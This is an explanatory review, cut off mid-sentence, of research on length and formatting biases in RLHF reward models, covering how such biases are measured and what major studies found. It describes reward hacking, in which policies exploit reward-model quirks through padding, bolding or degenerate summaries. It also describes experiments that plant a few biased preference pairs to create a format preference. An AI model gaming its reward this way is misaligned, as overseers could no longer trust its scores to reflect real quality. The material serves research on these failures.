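# Studies of length and style biases in reward models, and their limits

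## What is a reward model, and what counts as a bias in one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to measure how good the answer is. Companies that build language models use reward models because nobody can write a formula for what makes one summary or piece of advice better than another, but most people can say which of two they prefer. Developers collect many of these choices, fit a reward model to them, and train a language model to write answers that earn a high score. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release.

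A reward model's score is a stand-in for quality. If the answers people chose also tended to be longer or more neatly laid out, the model may learn to give higher scores for length or layout regardless of quality. Researchers have run many tests for such biases since 2020. To interpret these tests, readers need to know how the score is produced and how developers use it.

### How training produces the score

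An early and well-documented reward model comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a project at OpenAI. Hired labellers read Reddit posts and chose the better of two summaries of each post. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model that could already write summaries and added a small final layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number.

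Each comparison is a preference pair: two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred. To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the network gives answer 1 the score r₁ and answer 2 the score r₂, the model sets

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

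Training adjusts the network to give the choices people made the highest probability it can. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the real choice. Suppose the network scores answer 1 one point higher than answer 2. If the labeller chose answer 1, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores barely move. If the labeller chose answer 2, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

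The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training never fixes the overall level of a prompt's scores. If a poem written for one prompt scores 4 and tax advice written for another scores 2, that is no evidence that the poem is the better answer. Any study that pools scores from many prompts has to account for these differences in level.

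The formula does not include the reason for a choice either. A labeller who picks an answer for its accuracy and one who picks it for its tidy headings produce the same record. Using any feature that helps predict the choice lowers the penalty, even if no labeller cared about that feature and it only happened to correlate with ones they did care about. The labeller can also be a language model. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for tuning a language model directly on preference pairs now use labels from a strong language model, and these labels reflect any habits in that model's judgement.

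### What developers do with the score, and why small preferences grow

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the developer samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A third use is filtering data. The developer samples perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keeps the top scorers and trains on those in the ordinary way. The reward model can also replace the labeller in choosing which answer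 in a pair is preferred. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and made a new preference pair from the highest and the lowest.

Most of these uses ignore the size of the gap between two scores. Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer is long, has bold text and a cheerful opening, and invents an "autumn hormone". The other is short, plain and correct. The reward model FsfairX scores the first −3.0312 and the second −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a 50.4% chance that a person would prefer the wrong answer. The gap is also the smallest step that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent for numbers of this size, so it may be little more than rounding. Best-of-2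 would still return the wrong answer every time, and a dataset labelled by this model would record it as "preferred".

For best-of-N, only the order of the scores matters, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model need only get the order right. In reinforcement learning the size of the gaps matters too, and small preferences can grow a great deal. If β is the weight on the drift penalty, the policy that best trades score against drift multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(score/β). Suppose an attribute adds 0.3 points to the score, half of the starting model's answers have it, and the answers are otherwise equally good. In a single comparison, 0.3 points gives the answer with the attribute a 57% chance of being preferred. With β at 0.1, the odds shift by e³, a factor of about 20, and the attribute ends up in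 95% of answers. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but they move the policy toward it.

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without making the answer better, and it appeared in the first large experiments. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with progressively weaker drift penalties and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation lowered the labellers' ratings until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preference. OpenAI's account of the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, quotes a summary from a heavily optimised policy that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

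Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised against those. The gold score rose and then fell, both under reinforcement learning and under best-of-N with N as high as 60,000. They also analysed a toy case in which the small model's score is the true score plus random noise. Selecting for a high score then favours both real quality and lucky noise, in proportion to the variance of each. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, a fifth of any apparent gain is illusory. With well-behaved noise, though, the true score never falls and only rises less than the small model's score. Since the gold score did fall, simple noise can't be the full explanation. A style preference in the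 small model is another possible cause, though this experiment doesn't isolate it, because the same style can raise the score on many prompts and a policy can therefore learn to use it consistently.

How far a reward model can usefully be optimised depends on its training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives, and confirms experimentally, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so a developer needs about ten times as many comparisons to benefit from making N ten times larger. Both this experiment and that of Gao and colleagues measure quality with a gold model that is itself a reward model. If the gold model gives undeserved points for length,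 the results count length as quality throughout.

### When a preference counts as a bias

A reward model has to favour some attributes over others to be useful. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines biases as "consistent and undesirable preferences". It is harder to judge whether a preference is undesirable than whether it is consistent, because the same attribute can improve one answer and spoil another. A numbered list helps someone bleeding a radiator keep track of the steps, but it is jarring in a condolence note. A reward model might add the same half a point for the list in both cases, but only the second would be a fault. A bias is therefore a preference for an attribute that the quality of the answer does not justify. Reward scores alone can never establish a bias, because that requires a separate judgement of quality.

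Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on a leading benchmark, and found that it strongly favoured lists on 64 requests for how-to guides but not on a broad mix of 512 prompts. That preference could be a bias, or lists may suit how-to guides. To decide such cases, they used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an outside standard. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average but Claude picks the version with the attribute less than half the time.

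Other studies use other standards. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward model with human evaluators. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model favoured the edited version only 62.6% of the time, while the evaluators favoured it 76.4% of the time. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses factual accuracy as the standard in its test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The test includes only cases where the user's suggestion is plainly wrong, so that nobody can defend agreement as reasonable doubt.

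Whether a reward model counts as biased can depend on the standard used to judge it. OpenAI reports that its labellers tended to prefer longer summaries. A reward model that reproduces this preference works as intended if the standard is the labellers' judgments, but it has a length bias if the standard is what a busy reader needs. Two studies can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model is biased.

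### Three ways of measuring

The oldest approach is to collect ordinary answers and measure how the score correlates with an attribute, such as length. For an attribute that is either present or absent, the equivalent is the mean score of answers with it minus the mean score of answers without it. This takes little effort and uses text that models really produce. But longer answers may also contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) acknowledges that some of the link between reward and length reflects real informativeness, so a correlation alone doesn't prove bias. Rare attributes are also hard to study this way because very few of the collected answers may contain them.

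Researchers can instead count a reward model's errors on preference pairs where style and quality conflict. This requires pairs for which someone has already judged which answer is better. Shinoda and colleagues split the pairs in RewardBench by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. The reward model FsfairX chose correctly 95% of the time when it was longer and 78% of the time when it was shorter. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, has an Easy part in which the better answer is more stylish and a Hard part in which the worse answer is. However, pairs in which the better answer is shorter may be harder for reasons unrelated to length.

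The remaining method compares scores within counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer meant to differ in a single attribute. Wang and colleagues have a language model, the rewriter, make the smallest edit that adds the attribute, and they define the strength of the preference as the average of

score(with attribute) − score(without attribute)

over many prompts and answers. This comes closest to an experiment, provided that the rewriter changes nothing else. They used rewriters from three different companies to guard against the quirks of any one of them, and they concede that they cannot guarantee a clean edit. The result is also only a preference, and it takes the outside standard to turn it into a bias.

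These methods can give different estimates of the same bias. *RATE* (2024) applied both the simple with-and-without comparison and a rewriting method to the same reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than rewriting for length and complexity, and smaller effects for sentiment. A report that a reward model has a large length bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

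### Reward models, LLM judges and policies

Writers on this subject often cite evidence about LLM judges as if it applied to reward models. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that is given written instructions and asked which of two answers is better. It normally returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation, whereas a reward model returns only a number. The judge instructions that Lambert reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench include an order to disregard length. Such an order is easy to reword, but a standard reward model has no instructions to change. Lambert also notes that GPT-4 is known to have a length bias and to favour text like its own, which is evidence about a judge. It becomes relevant to a reward model if the reward model was trained on GPT-4's labels, and even then someone needs to test whether it inherited those biases. Judges also matter when they serve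 as the outside standard for identifying bias. Under the criterion of Wang and colleagues, a fault that Claude shares with the reward model would not register as a bias.

A reward model's bias may not appear in the policy, the model that writes the answers. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B often gives a higher score to text with redundant spaces between the words, but none of the ordinary answers they checked had triple spacing. A policy that never tries triple spaces is never rewarded for them, and they accept that a language model may not learn such a bias. A bias in the policy also may not come from the reward model. A chatbot's long-winded or timid answers may come from the examples it imitated before any reward model was involved, or from the way its makers deployed it. When chatbots in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, users blamed too much RLHF,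 but Lambert notes that part of the cause lay in settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation.

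## Do reward models favour longer answers?

Reward models built between 2020 and 2023 generally gave longer answers higher scores. Several newer ones give padded answers lower scores, at least in mathematics, and sometimes the penalty is so large that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one.

### Early evidence

The first evidence came from human judgements of a policy's summaries, so it was only indirectly about the reward model used to train the policy. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the effect of length by using only Reddit posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or word fragments) long. Their policies still learned to write longer summaries than the Reddit users had. Labellers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the users' own about 70% of the time. To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a logistic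 regression that predicted each choice from the source of each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. For summaries of equal length, it predicted that labellers would prefer the policy's about 65% of the time. Length therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the policy's lead over an even split.

This calculation measures how much the labellers' choices depended on length, but not whether the reward model gave length more weight than they did. The study's test with edited summaries suggests that the reward model did, since it favoured shortening edits less often than human evaluators did.

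Three years later, in *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on an Anthropic dialogue dataset in which people had picked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They then used it to score 4,000 answers from a language model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and plotted the scores against answer length. Longer answers tended to score higher, a correlation they call strong. In their account, annotators may prefer longer replies, and length is so easy to learn that the reward model uses it as a shortcut.

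An example from Shen and colleagues shows how hard it is to say when extra length is a fault. A user asks for a sentence containing the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine". Before reinforcement learning, the policy wrote 18 words about a brother who never puts off repairs. Afterwards, it wrote 31 words about fixing small problems with a car before they grow. The longer version uses the proverb correctly and makes its meaning clearer, though Shen and colleagues present the change as a decline.

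### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The plot of 4,000 answers has another problem, which also affects many later studies. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers can compute the correlation between score and length across all answers at once (the pooled correlation), or compute it separately for each prompt's answers and average the results (the within-prompt correlation). The two can have opposite signs, as in this invented example with two prompts and three answers to each.

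| Prompt | Shortest answer | Middle answer | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 10 words, score 2 | 20 words, score 1 | 30 words, score 0 |
| How does a refrigerator work? | 110 words, score 5 | 120 words, score 4 | 130 words, score 3 |

Within each prompt, the score falls by one point for every ten extra words, so the correlation between length and score is −1. Across all six answers, the correlation is +0.79, because the refrigerator question needs longer answers and its scores happen to be higher. That difference in scores may be meaningless, since Bradley–Terry training does not determine the overall level of a prompt's scores.

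Best-of-3 sampling with this reward model would return the shortest answer both times. The within-prompt correlation is therefore the one that matters for best-of-N. It is also more relevant for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's answers but not the prompts it gets. Shen and colleagues pooled answers across prompts, so some of the slope in their plot could come from differences between the prompts.

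### How much of the reward gain came from length

Researchers had noticed since 2020 that answers grow longer during reinforcement learning, and had mostly put this down to the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement in reward consisted of added length. They used three datasets:

- WebGPT holds 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between long answers to general questions.
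- Stack holds 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes standing in for a labeller's choice.
- RLCD holds 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. A language model wrote both replies under different instructions, for example with a request to be unhelpful added for one of them, and the instruction settled which reply counted as better.

For each dataset they trained a reward model and then a policy, starting from versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama.

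| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation of score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at fixed length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
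| Win rate against the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

"A Long Way to Go" separates the effect of length from other changes by sorting answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. It subtracts the average score before training from the average score after it in each bucket, then averages these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if answers had kept their length. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 at fixed length. The fixed-length gain was 0.25 out of 0.94 on RLCD and 0.48 out of 0.89 on Stack, where the policy started close to the maximum length and so had little room to gain by writing more.

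The 2% figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because training lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets contained many answers from both before and after training. The researchers therefore trained a second policy with three times the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. This policy's reward rose by only 0.20, and 15% of that gain remained when length was held fixed.

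The buckets also mix prompts. Before training, a bucket of 200-token answers mostly holds answers to questions that call for that length, but after training it also holds answers to many other questions. If the questions that call for long answers also have higher score levels, this method hides some real improvement.

The within-prompt correlations avoid both problems. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between score and length within each set of eight. The average correlations for the three reward models ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. This is strong evidence that these models gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, though some of the higher scores may reflect better answers.

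### Training on length alone

In their most striking experiment, Singhal and colleagues dropped the learned reward model and rewarded the policy for length only. The reward was

1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and one of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5. The content of the answer has no effect on it.

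They compared the resulting policies with the starting model on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The judges were 12 simulated annotators, made by prompting OpenAI's language models to choose between two answers. The policies trained only to hit a target length beat the starting model about as often as those trained with a reward model, and slightly more often on two of the three datasets.

The researchers concede that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't explain the whole result. They sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the length-only policy won 56% with answers that averaged 118 tokens. Removing the drift penalty also made the length-only policy worse on WebGPT and RLCD, even though its answers grew longer. The researchers suspect that the penalty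 discourages repetition and other padding that the starting model would be unlikely to write, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully.

The experiment gives stronger evidence against the evaluation than against the reward models. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the experiment would not have detected a modest advantage for the learned reward. But anyone who saw only the 58% on WebGPT would have concluded that the policy had learned something about good answers from the reward model, when a simple length target does nearly as well.

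### Where the preference came from

The preference pairs were only mildly skewed towards length, and the size of the skew doesn't predict the strength of the bias. WebGPT has the weakest skew of the three datasets but the strongest within-prompt correlation. Its reward model was also the least accurate, matching held-out labels 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for always picking the longer answer.

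To find out why, Singhal and colleagues recorded the margin by which the reward model scored the preferred answer above the other one, for every training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. When the model did score one answer far above the other, it usually favoured the longer one, whether or not that was the preferred answer. A minority of pairs in which length alone could predict the preference seems to have had a disproportionate influence on the reward model. This may be why balancing the data by length, which they also tried, did not reliably remove the correlation.

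Reinforcement learning then magnified the preference for length. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports this from work at Google with the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. In the preference pairs, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, the policy's summaries were about twice as long as before, and far longer than either kind in the data.

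The researchers had hoped to prevent such drift by averaging the scores of five reward models. All five had the same architecture and preference data, but their underlying language models were pretrained separately from different random starts. The summaries also doubled in length under the averaged score, so the cause was not a quirk of one network. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy starts producing summaries very different from those in the training pairs, and that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction there. They also report that the policy copied more from the original posts, because the longest sequence of characters shared between post and summary doubled. Since the summaries had also doubled in length, the copied share may hardly have changed.

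In another experiment from the same work, the researchers trained policies to summarise news articles and rewarded summaries that the article supported. The reward model had learned from labels on individual statements instead of preference pairs. The summaries quickly became shorter instead of longer and dropped numbers, presumably because a brief, vague statement is easier to support than a detailed one. Reinforcement learning does not inherently lengthen answers, and its effect on length depends on what the reward favours.

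### Newer reward models and the maths test

The studies so far used older reward models that are not in the same class as those of 2025 and 2026, and developers have since tried to remove length bias from their training data. Researchers still make the general claim, however. In 2026, Kim, Oh and Lee wrote in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* that reward models trained for RLHF often confuse verbosity with quality.

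*PIKA* (2025), a paper about a synthetic training dataset, found a milder preference for length in an analysis of 5,000 prompts with five scored answers each. The reward model's chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, at 5,343 characters against 4,969. The longest of the five answers won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The pooled correlation between score and length was 0.31, so length accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores. These answers were already long, at around 1,300 tokens, so the analysis gives little evidence of how the reward model would compare a one-paragraph answer with a full page.

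For *One Bias After Another*, a group at Stanford University designed a test in which the right choice is always clear. They asked a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to solve grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K collection 100 times each. From these attempts they took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then told the same model to make the correct solution much more verbose by adding explanation and context while keeping the same answer. The verbose versions averaged 477 words.

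A reward model passes on a problem if it scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. The group ran the test once with the concise correct solution and once with the verbose one. A reward model with no length bias in this sense should pass equally often in both runs.

They tested five reward models. The oldest, from the OpenAssistant project in 2023, uses the language model DeBERTa. Three are from Skywork's V2 series and share a training procedure but start from different language models. One of these, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. The fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The last column below gives each model's pooled correlation between score and length on the much broader set of prompts in RewardBench2.

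| Reward model | Passes with concise correct solution | Passes with verbose correct solution | Difference in points | Pooled correlation on RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |

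DeBERTa shows the usual bias towards longer answers in an extreme form. When the two solutions are of similar length, it does no better than chance, so it apparently can't tell correct arithmetic from incorrect. When the correct solution is almost three times as long as the incorrect one, DeBERTa picks it 84% of the time. On its own, that figure might make DeBERTa look like the best of the five models at maths.

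The other four show the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B does worst, ranking a wrong solution above the correct one 44% of the time when the correct one is verbose and 19% when it is concise. Padding therefore changed its choice from right to wrong on at least a quarter of the problems. The Stanford group thinks developers overcorrected when they curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but the group did not test it by training one reward model on curated data and another on uncurated data.

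Part of the drop may be justified, because verbose rewriting changes more than length. A small language model that gets some of these problems wrong may add an error or a confusing remark in 300 extra words, and a reward model should score the solution lower for that. Even flawless padding makes a solution less pleasant to read, so a somewhat lower score is defensible. Scoring it below a wrong answer is harder to defend, and the group's standard is that verbosity alone should never make a reward model prefer an incorrect solution.

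### Two signs for the same model

The pooled correlations in the last column of the table are positive for all five models, which seems to contradict the maths test, where four of them penalise verbosity. Anyone who had measured only the correlation on RewardBench2 would have reported that all five favour length.

As in the refrigerator example, part of the explanation is that RewardBench2 mixes prompts that call for very different lengths. The Stanford group measured the within-prompt correlation using 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to a chatbot. Its average size across the five reward models was 0.10, and among 64 solutions to the same GSM8K problem it was 0.076. These figures are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, although the prompts and policies differ. They suggest that the maths test shows a weakness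 that ordinary sampling rarely exposes, since a policy seldom writes one solution three times as long as another. But reinforcement learning can push answers much further from their usual length, as the doubled summaries showed.

Researchers who rely on the pooled correlation between score and length can misjudge whether a length correction has worked. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) proposed estimating how the score varies with length across a whole collection of answers and subtracting that trend. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by an overlapping group of researchers, applied this correction to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newer models ended up with negative correlations, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before the correction. On GSM8K, the correction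 left all five models with positive within-prompt correlations.

### Is length bias still a general rule?

The maths test makes "reward models favour longer answers" a poor description of reward models in general, though it doesn't overturn the older findings about older models. Any preference for length has to come from the preference pairs, the underlying language model and the way developers handle both, all of which have changed since 2023.

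The evidence does not support a general rule that modern reward models penalise length, any more than it supports the old rule that reward models favour it. Only one older model was tested on maths, and it differs from the newer ones in size, design and mathematical ability as well as age. Three of the four newer models share a training procedure, so the reversal has been seen in only two independent cases. The test also covers only maths, where extra words cannot make a correct answer more correct. A longer reply to a request for travel advice may cover more of what the user needs to know. The same reward model could undervalue length in maths and overvalue it in open-ended advice, and an average over both would show almost no bias.

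The distinction matters to anyone who corrects for length by default. One widely used correction deducts a fixed amount for every character, and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* tests it at 0.001 points per character. The verbose maths solutions are about 300 words, or roughly 1,800 characters, longer than the concise ones, so this penalty would lower their scores by a further 1.8 points. That would make AllenAI-Llama-8B's existing error worse. The change is large for this reward model, which scores the better answers on RewardBench2 only 2.8 points above the worse ones on average.

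## Do they favour formatting, even over correctness?

Most of the reward models examined in 2024 favoured bold text, and some also favoured lists and links. When a wrong answer was longer or better formatted than the correct one, the leading reward model of that year chose the wrong one more than half the time. The best model released since makes this mistake much less often, but other recent ones still make it regularly.

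Formatting is in one respect easier to study than length, because a researcher can remove the bolding from an answer without changing its words, but can't shorten the answer without cutting some of them.

### Testing one format at a time

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied seven features: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are five countries". They first counted how often each appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of existing datasets. In one dataset of about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, 18.5% of preferred answers contained an exclamation mark, against 15.8% of rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour long answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings,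 and that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. These counts can't show that the format caused the choice, because better language models may also use more formatting.

They ran a more controlled test on reward models and LLM judges. They collected answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from seven open language models, picked out those with a given format, and removed it. This produced 200 counterfactual pairs per format. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the version with the format, with ties counted as half. No people took part in this test, so there is no human figure for comparison.

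| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic (judge) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

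The two judges favoured every format. All three reward models favoured bold text and responses without exclamation marks, but they differed on the other formats. FsfairX, for example, preferred the version without emojis 85% of the time. Zhang and colleagues write that FsfairX shows bias for everything except emojis and exclamation marks, and that ArmoRM has less format bias. But they also say that an unbiased model should score close to 50%, and by that standard a strong preference against a format is a bias too. With 200 pairs, chance would rarely move a figure more than seven points from 50%, so ArmoRM's 27% for links shows a clear bias against them.

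OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. It favours bold text less than FsfairX does, but it favours lists more.

A format can have a high win rate while adding little to the score. If bold text makes an answer slightly easier to skim, a perfect reward model could prefer the bold version every time by a tiny margin. The edits also differ in how much they remove, since deleting a link, unlike deleting asterisks, takes away something the reader could have used.

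When Zhang and colleagues removed the exclamation marks from answers and changed nothing else, FsfairX preferred the version without them 71.5% of the time. Shinoda and colleagues' results on ordinary pairs from RewardBench suggest the opposite preference: FsfairX chose correctly 91% of the time when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71% when it had fewer. Confounding probably explains the difference. Answers with exclamation marks may also be longer and chattier, and FsfairX may be rewarding those qualities.

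Zhang and colleagues also give examples in which formatting reversed a judgement about content. In one, the task is to find the length of the shadow cast by a 60-metre building when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers both reach 148.51 metres. GPT-4 preferred the one with more rigorous notation, but switched to the other when the researchers added bold text to it. Since both answers are correct, the example shows formatting outweighing only a small difference in quality. It also involves a judge rather than a reward model, and the researchers chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

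### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues studied how a reward model picks up such a preference by deliberately adding one to its training data. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and deleted every sample containing the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, and tested it on counterfactual pairs like those above.

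| Share of planted pairs | Preference for bold, after planting bold pairs | Preference for lists, after planting list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The planted pairs make up only 0.70% of the data, or a few hundred pairs. They have so much influence because the two answers in each pair differ only in format, so the network has nothing else to use to predict the label. The rest of the data contains no examples of the format, so it can't offset their effect.

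These conditions are unusually favourable to the bias. In ordinary preference data, formatted answers are sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, and they differ in many other ways from the answers they are compared with. The researchers also made the test pairs the same way as the planted ones. The experiment shows that a few consistent examples can create a strong preference, but not that a 1% tilt in an ordinary dataset would.

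Policies then exploited the planted preferences. When a reward model biased towards bold text and lists picked the best of N answers from the Llama 3 chat model, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose under the reward model trained without the planted pairs, though usually by less.

Training changed the policy much more. Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. In the one-round version, the starting policy answered all 60,000 prompts before training. In the iterative version, they split the prompts into three batches, and the policy trained on each batch before answering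 the next.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| One-round DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The starting policy almost never used bold text, so the reward model had few chances to reward it in a single round. If 0.4% of the policy's answers contained bold text, only about one prompt in 50 would have a bold answer among its five. In the iterative version, each round made bold answers more common, so the reward model had more of them to select in the next round.

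Such a rise can happen without a planted bias. Zhang and colleagues also measured a policy that another project had trained from the same model, using iterative DPO with a different reward model. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

Their own iterative policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Over the same training, its score on a coding test fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and its score on grade-school maths rose from 76.9% to 80.5%. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may be real, but GPT-4 favours bold text and lists, and the adjustment corrects only for length.

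### How RM-Bench sets style against correctness

None of this yet shows a reward model choosing a wrong answer because of its formatting. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark of the time, was poorly suited to testing for this. Zhang and colleagues found that only the better answer had bold text in 1.4% of the pairs in its chat section, and that there were no pairs in which only the worse answer did, so a preference for bold text would not lower a reward model's score there. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) is among the papers to note a different problem in the maths section. A reward model could choose correctly there from the layout alone, because the preferred solution often has its final result in a box, while the rejected one has it after the heading "# Answer".

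*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that separates formatting from correctness. Its 1,327 prompts comprise 129 in chat, 228 in coding, 529 in maths and 441 in safety. Each has a correct and an incorrect answer, usually both written by GPT-4o, so that a reward model can't choose correctly just by recognising a stronger model's writing. For maths and coding, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had a right and a wrong solution, which they checked against known answers or software tests. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For safety, the better answer either refuses a dangerous request or helps with one that only sounds dangerous.

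GPT-4o's answers are usually detailed and come with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarise the plain version to make a short one. Each prompt now has three correct and three incorrect answers. Comparing every correct one with every incorrect one gives nine pairs:

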